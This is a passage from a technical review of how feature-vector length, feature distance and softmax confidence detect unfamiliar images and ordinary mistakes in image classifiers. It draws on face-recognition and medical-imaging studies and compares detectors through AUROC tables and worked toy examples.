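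Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, independently developed a very similar method. They measured average feature norms in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| With normalised logits | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| With normalised features | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

After ordinary training, the feature vectors of familiar images are on average only 13% longer than those of unfamiliar images. After training with normalised features, they are six times as long. The classifier's accuracy is almost the same, at 94.9% with normalised features and 94.8% without.

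Regmi and colleagues used the original lengths again when they computed the softmax probability for detection, so that short vectors would lower the confidence. With a threshold that 95% of familiar images pass, 19.7% of unfamiliar images passed too. When they normalised the vectors at this stage as well, 48.7% passed, which is direct evidence that the length was useful in this network. The method raised the AUROC of the softmax probability less for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (from 0.790 to 0.832) than for CIFAR-10 (from 0.907 to 0.965).

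Given these results, the high AUROCs that Park and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 may owe as much to how their networks were trained as to any general property of feature vectors. Haas and colleagues point out that those networks had a projection head and trained for 800 passes, far longer than usual. Their training also normalised the vector that the final classification step received.

### Unfamiliar images with long vectors

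A few very large activations can make an unfamiliar image's vector long. Sun, Guo and Li based their 2021 method ReAct on this observation, according to Yu and colleagues. ReAct reduces every activation above a chosen limit to that limit. Suppose a familiar image has activations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and an unfamiliar one has (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 3). The L2 norms are 2.0 and 3.0, so the unfamiliar image looks more familiar. With a limit of 1, its norm falls to 1.1 and the order is right again. (The L1 norm gets this example right without any clipping, because it gives less weight to a single large value.)

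In tests by Yu and colleagues, ReAct was very effective on some networks and harmful on others. They combined it with the energy score, which is usually high for familiar images. This score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping raised the average AUROC from 0.862 to 0.930. For VGG16, it lowered the AUROC from 0.881 to 0.390, worse than guessing. Very large activations may be a sign of unfamiliar images in one network and of familiar ones in another.

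Inputs far from all the training data can also have long feature vectors. In a 2019 paper that Yu and colleagues cite, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf studied why ReLU networks are highly confident about such inputs. A simple case is a network without biases, given an image whose pixel values have all been multiplied by 20. Each convolution's sums become 20 times as large, the ReLU lets the positive ones through unchanged, and pooling preserves the factor, so the feature vector becomes 20 times as long and keeps its direction. An input with a feature norm of 1 and a top probability of 37% in the earlier table would then have a norm of 20 and a top probability of 87%. Biases matter less as the input grows, so they don't prevent this.

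Pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how far a photograph can go in this way. But the example shows that unfamiliar inputs are not guaranteed to have short vectors. Whether they do depends on what the network learned and which inputs the researchers tried.

Short vectors can mislead some other detectors. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the vectors normally vary in each direction. A large distance is supposed to mean that the image is unfamiliar. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that this detector works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others, and linked the difference to large variations in vector length. *Mahalanobis++* reports that in the transformer SwinV2-B, images with shorter vectors had smaller distances whether or not they were familiar. The detector therefore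 accepted unfamiliar images with short vectors, which a length-based detector would have caught. Rescaling all the vectors to the same length fixed much of the problem.

### How much length to keep

Some detectors use both the direction and the length of the feature vector. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes one that subtracts the average vector from the feature vector, measures how well the result lines up with the weights of the predicted class, and adds a term for length. The best balance between direction and length seems to depend on the dataset.

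Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this in June 2026 by removing only part of the length. They replace the feature vector a with

a / ‖a‖^α

where α is between 0 and 1. At 0 the vector doesn't change, and at 1 every vector has length 1. In between, long vectors remain longer than short ones, but by less. With α at 0.2, vectors of length 5 and 20 shrink to 3.6 and 11.0, so the second is three times as long as the first instead of four.

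They tried this with several detectors, and the table gives the AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-200, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. FOLD, their own detector, measures how sharply the energy score curves as the feature vector changes. The curvature is close to zero when the softmax gives one class nearly all the probability, so it is partly another measure of confidence.

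| Training pictures | Detector | Full length | Part of the length | No length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | FOLD | 0.897 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax probability | 0.874 | 0.883 | 0.877 |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 0.875 | 0.874 | 0.649 |
| ImageNet-200 | FOLD | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.622 |

The detectors did better without the length on CIFAR-10, but removing it made the energy score and FOLD perform much worse on ImageNet-200. Park, Jung and colleagues conclude that direction is often enough for simple datasets, where very long vectors mainly add false confidence, but that length carries useful detail in more varied datasets. They recommend an α close to 1 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 for ImageNet.

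Setting every length to 1 removes the differences in length between images, but it also makes all the logits very small, which may cause part of the damage on ImageNet-200. Suppose one of 200 classes scores 0.5 per unit of length and the others score 0. At length 20, the energy is 10.0, compared with 5.3 for an image that gives every class 0. At length 1, the two energies differ by only 0.003, and tiny changes in the other logits could hide the difference. Rescaling every vector to length 20 would remove the same information without this side effect. The softmax probability is less vulnerable because it depends on the differences between logits, and it did slightly better without the length than with it, even on ImageNet-200. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the best treatment of length varies by dataset and detector than that ImageNet classifiers need length.

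Park, Jung and colleagues also compared FOLD with other detectors on OpenOOD, a widely used set of tests that includes unfamiliar images, some similar to the training data and some very different from it. The figures for the older detectors come from OpenOOD's 2023 results. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image is from the closest training images in feature space. ReAct is combined here with the energy score.

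| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.885 | 0.826 |
| ReAct | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.872 |
| FOLD | 0.925 | 0.819 | 0.887 | 0.857 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.923 | 0.822 | 0.891 | 0.880 |

FOLD averages 0.872 over the four datasets, about one point above the nearest-neighbour detector's 0.862. An automatic version sets α using only familiar images, which is necessary when the unfamiliar images aren't known in advance. It averages 0.862, the same as the nearest-neighbour detector.

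None of the detectors compared uses the norm alone. Even FOLD with ReAct, which has the best average, would accept about 40% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Unfamiliar images are only one source of error, and detecting them does not establish whether a short vector is also a sign of a blurred picture or an ordinary mistake on a familiar class.

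## Feature length, image quality and ordinary mistakes

A classifier can also be wrong about a familiar kind of image, for example by labelling a dog "cat". A detector of unfamiliar images may miss this mistake, because the network was trained on thousands of similar dogs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, point out that a deployed classifier mostly receives familiar kinds of image, and that mistakes on them are common. Researchers call the task of spotting these mistakes failure prediction.

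### Length as a measure of face quality

The clearest link between feature length and image quality comes from face recognition. Face-recognition systems usually compare two photographs by the angle between their feature vectors. The vectors' lengths don't affect the comparison, so they can carry other information. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which the length reflected the quality of the photograph.

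Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, trained a network to produce this link. They started from ArcFace, a common training loss that treats each person in the training set as a class. Let θₖ be the angle between a photograph's feature vector and the direction that stands for person k, and let y be the right person. During training, ArcFace adds a fixed margin to θ_y, so the network has to place the photograph closer to the right person than it would otherwise need to. MagFace makes this margin depend on the vector's length, a, and adds a penalty for short vectors:

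loss = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m(a))) / (exp(s cos(θ_y + m(a))) + Σ exp(s cos θₖ)) ] + λ g(a)

The sum runs over all the other people, and s and λ are constants. As feature length grows, the margin m(a) increases and the penalty g(a) decreases. This example has only two people and made-up angles, with s set to 64 as in the experiments.

| Photograph | Angle to the right person | Angle to the other person | First term, short vector (margin 10°) | First term, long vector (margin 30°) |
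|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20° | 80° | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blurred | 50° | 70° | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Lengthening the clear photograph's vector doesn't increase the first term and reduces the penalty, so training makes it long. The same change would sharply increase the blurred photograph's loss, so its vector stays short. Meng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on m, g and λ, a single length minimises each photograph's loss, and that this length increases as the vector gets closer to the right person and further from everyone else. The proof covers only this length, so it doesn't guarantee that a network will give new photographs suitable lengths.

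To test this, Meng and colleagues took photographs from three other collections and discarded those with the shortest vectors. They measured how often the system failed to match two of the remaining photographs of the same person, using a threshold at which it wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of different people. Discarding photographs by vector length consistently gave a lower failure rate than discarding them by any of six other quality measures. This was also true when a separate ArcFace network did the matching, so the length reflected something about the photographs and not just a quirk of one network.

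"Quality" here means how easy a face is to recognise. As the vector's length rose from 20 to 40, faces went from blurred, partly hidden or in profile to clear and frontal. A sharp photograph of a face in profile can therefore have a short vector.

### Ordinary training and the norm

MagFace's training rewards long vectors for easy faces, so its success doesn't show that ordinary classifiers also link length to quality. A comparison by Meng and colleagues suggests they may not. After training with the ordinary softmax loss, a face's loss was almost independent of its vector's length. With ArcFace, the shortest vectors among hard faces were longer than the shortest among easy ones, the opposite of what a quality measure should show. Only MagFace produced a strong correlation between a vector's length and how closely the face matched the right person.

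Other kinds of training can link vector length to mistakes without being designed to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) reports significantly shorter output vectors for misclassified images. Its networks were trained to match the direction of a word's representation, so their loss depended on angles, like the losses used for faces.

In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the norm directly on an ordinary classifier's mistakes. They trained each of three network designs five times on 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives average AUROCs for ResNet-50, using nine collections of unfamiliar images.

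| Score | Correct predictions against mistakes | Correct predictions against unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.904 | 0.910 |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 |
| L1 norm | 0.481 | 0.782 |

The norm helps detect unfamiliar images but is no better than guessing at detecting mistakes. In MobileNetV2 it was also close to guessing, at 0.536. In DenseNet-121 it scored 0.369, so misclassified images tended to have longer vectors than correctly classified ones. This may be because an image with evidence for two classes activates the units of both.

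The length alone is almost no help in identifying ResNet-50's mistakes, so the softmax probability probably ranks them well mostly because of the vector's direction. How well the norm detected unfamiliar images also varied a lot. Its AUROC was 0.973 for microscope images of bowel tissue but only 0.523 for ImageNet classes that resembled the 200 in the training set. A photo of a dog that looks like a cat is even closer to the training data, so the norm unsurprisingly fails there too.

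### Distance from the predicted class

Feature distance is a more promising signal because it accounts for direction. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network was overconfident on the 1,000 images used to fit the combined scores. Its top probability averaged 0.981, but it classified only 92.4% of them correctly.

Gogulapati rescaled each of the 512 units to have mean 0 and variance 1, averaged the vectors of correctly classified images in each class, and measured the distance from a new image's vector to the average for its predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with the softmax probability and the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The table gives the results on 10,000 test images, 708 of which the network misclassified.

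| Score | AUROC | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.923 | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 8 |
| Probability and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| All three | 0.881 | 34 |

Misclassified images lay further from their predicted class on average (0.714 compared with 0.558). But distance was less effective than confidence for ranking them, and adding it to the other signals made the ranking worse. The drop from 0.924 to 0.881 is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. However, Gogulapati trained only one network, so another training run might give a different result.

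Adding a useful signal shouldn't make a combination worse, because the regression could give it no weight. Gogulapati suggests that the regression may be partly at fault, since it estimates the probability of a mistake and isn't trained to rank images. Most correct predictions have probabilities very close to 1, so even a little noise from the distance can reorder them. The regression's training data also included only 76 mistakes.

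Because of its weaker ranking, the three-signal score accepted fewer images than entropy did. Gogulapati looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted predictions below 5% with a statistical guarantee. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the threshold, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-signal score accepted 80.6%. With 250, entropy accepted 70.8%, but no threshold for the three-signal score met the guarantee.

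Despite its name, ShiftGuard reports no results on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images. Its result also doesn't apply directly to feature length. If a class average has length 10, vectors of length 7 and 13 in the same direction are both 3 away from it, so distance doesn't distinguish an unusually long vector from an unusually short one. Neither length nor distance directly measures how close the runner-up class came to being predicted.

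### A typical-looking mistake

A score can detect unusual images and still miss mistakes. For example, suppose a network has one unit for cat features and one for dog features, and each class's logit is half its unit's activation. An average cat image gives activations of 10 in the cat unit and 2 in the dog unit.

| Image | Activations | Prediction | Probability of cat | Length | Distance from the average cat |
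|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | (10, 2) | Cat | 98% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Blurred cat | (4, 1) | Cat | 82% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Clear dog that might be a cat | (7.5, 7) | Cat (wrong) | 56% | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Clear dog that looks just like a cat | (9.5, 2.5) | Cat (wrong) | 97% | 9.8 | 0.7 |

Feature length flags the blurred cat, which the network classified correctly, but neither dog. Distance flags the first dog but ranks the blurred cat as even more suspicious. The first dog correctly gets the lowest probability. None of the three scores flags the last dog, whose photograph is clear and has a normal feature length and an activation pattern typical of cats.

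Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict by comparing the best possible rules for the two tasks. If rejecting an image costs c times as much as making a mistake, the best rule for avoiding mistakes is to accept the answer when

maxₖ P(k | x) ≥ 1 − c

where P(k | x) is the true probability of class k given image x. If a share π of all images are familiar, the best rule for rejecting unfamiliar ones is to accept the image when

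p(x | familiar) / p(x | unfamiliar) > (1 − π) / π

The first rule rejects an image when no known class is clearly more likely than the others, and the second rejects it when such images are too rare among familiar ones compared with unfamiliar ones. Suppose a single number describes each image, and two equally common classes follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. An image at 0 has a 50% chance of belonging to either class, so the first rule rejects it, even though images near 0 are slightly more common than images near 1, the centre of a class. An image at 4 is about a hundred times rarer, so the second rule is likely to reject it, even though, if it belongs to one of the two classes, it is almost certainly the one centred on 1.

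Zhu and colleagues found that methods for detecting unfamiliar images usually made mistakes harder to detect. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100, the softmax probability separated correct predictions from mistakes with an AUROC of 0.849. The energy score reached 0.768, and clipping large activations with ReAct reduced this to 0.749. Regmi and colleagues found that training with normalised logits greatly widened the gap in feature length between familiar and unfamiliar images. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, this training gave the ResNet-110 an AUROC of 0.796 on CIFAR-100, and it lowered the AUROC for all three network designs tested, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

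*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) proposes that mistakes come from features that were rare in training, and reports that a simple model of how common each feature vector is can detect these mistakes. Gogulapati's distances partly support this, since their AUROC of 0.822 is far better than guessing. The harder test is whether such a measurement detects mistakes that the softmax probability misses.

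### Comparing the layers' votes

If an image of a dog produces activations just like a cat's in the last hidden layer, its activations in earlier layers might look less like a cat's. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) use this idea in a score called MACS, described in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They computed it for two networks trained on CIFAR-100, using 13 layers of VGG16 and 25 of a vision transformer.

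1. Compress the input to each chosen layer into a short list of numbers, keeping the directions that the layer's weights amplify most.
2. Group the lists from the training images into clusters, and record how often each class appears in each cluster.
3. For a new image, find which clusters it falls into at each layer. The classes common in those clusters are the layer's "vote".
4. Compare the votes from all the layers with the average votes for confident, correct training images of the predicted class. The score is the cosine similarity between the two.

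On ordinary mistakes, MACS still did worse than the softmax probability.

| Score | VGG16 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| MACS | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.46 | 0.72 |

MACS was slightly better than the softmax probability at screening out VGG16's mistakes at one useful threshold. When 95% of the network's correct predictions passed, 63% of its mistakes also passed with MACS, compared with 65% with the softmax probability. Neither score would be a reliable filter on its own.

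MACS was much more useful against deliberate attacks, in which tiny changes to the pixels make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. For one such attack on the transformer, MACS had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the softmax probability. Capelli and colleagues conclude that internal activations help when the network makes mistakes with high confidence, and that output scores work well for low-confidence mistakes. MACS also rejected more blurred and otherwise corrupted images, but that test counted rejecting any corrupted image as correct, even if the network had classified it correctly.

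### Rulers in medical images

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found in medical images the same split between the two tasks. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without annotations, then tested them on images with these artefacts. The table compares the AUROCs of the softmax probability and a Mahalanobis distance measured in an early layer.

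| Images and network | Artefact: probability | Artefact: distance | Wrong diagnosis: probability | Wrong diagnosis: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.640 | 0.621 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 0.519 | 0.725 | 0.620 | 0.578 |
| Breast, ResNet-18 | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| Breast, VGG16 | 0.524 | 0.725 | 0.624 | 0.522 |

The distance was much better than the softmax probability for detecting artefacts and worse for detecting wrong diagnoses, though only slightly worse in the first row. The artefacts had little effect on the softmax probability, and some made the network more confident. The researchers confirmed this by editing the artefacts out of all 478 affected images and rerunning the networks.

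The edited images also exposed a problem with using AUROC to judge failure prediction. Some diagnoses were correct only while the artefact was present. When Anthony and Kamnitsas kept only high-confidence predictions, these diagnoses made up a larger share of the predictions on images with artefacts. They count as successes in the AUROC, although the network relied on the artefact and might fail at a hospital that uses rulers differently.

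Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore recommend using both scores, first distance to discard unusual images, then confidence to discard uncertain predictions. The remaining predictions were more accurate, and fewer of them depended on an artefact. Using both filters also discarded more images than either filter alone, which could account for some of the gain in accuracy.

### Adding internal measurements to confidence

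Xia and Bouganis designed a way to use the norm without letting it spoil the ranking of familiar images. With top probability p and norm n, their score is

−(1 − p) · (1 + exp(−(n − a)/d))

where d is the standard deviation of the norm on familiar images and a is three standard deviations below its mean. The first factor is the network's doubt. For an image of average norm, the second factor is 1.05, so the norm hardly matters. For an image four standard deviations below the mean, it is 3.7, and a doubt of 0.10 becomes 0.37. On ResNet-50, this raised the AUROC for unfamiliar images from 0.910 to 0.915 and lowered the AUROC for mistakes by less than 0.002.

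Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested this combination on the kind of shifted images that ShiftGuard lacks. They used ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, a set of unusually difficult photographs, and a set of drawings and other renditions, all showing familiar classes. They also tested their own method, CANARY, which first removes the 512 directions in which the feature vectors of correctly classified training images vary most. It then uses what remains of the vectors to measure the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class. Finally, it combines this distance with the softmax probability, which gets most of the weight. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting mistakes.

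| Network | Softmax probability | With the norm | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.836 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

Adding the norm made the ranking slightly worse in all three networks, but it helped in DINOv2, whose features were learned without labels, raising the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.855. These averages don't rule out a link between the norm and image quality, because each AUROC compares images with the same kind and strength of corruption. Adding a score that measured only how badly an image was blurred would therefore not raise the AUROC.

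CANARY's gains are small but consistent. Its AUROC matched or beat the softmax probability's in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shift, across five networks, and was at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. Its largest gains came on the natural shifts and in networks whose softmax probability had a low AUROC.

Shin and Kim also suggest why most feature distances add so little. Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the distance alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with the softmax probability. The head already uses the directions that separate the classes, so a distance along those directions mostly repeats information already in the probability. CANARY keeps directions that the head uses less.

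A single unit's activation can also warn of an error, if researchers know which class the network predicted. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) reports that when a network predicted "syringe" and one unit had a low activation, the error rate was 35%, about 15 points above the rate for all "syringe" predictions. For "impala", a different unit identified a group with an error rate of 63%, about 28 points above that class's usual rate. The norm combines all the units, so high activations in some can hide a low activation in another.

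Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a confident mistake on an image whose features are typical of the wrong class, like the last dog in the toy example. If a dog's feature vector were identical to a cat's, any score computed from it would be the same for both images. To tell them apart, a detector would need information from earlier layers or from the image itself.
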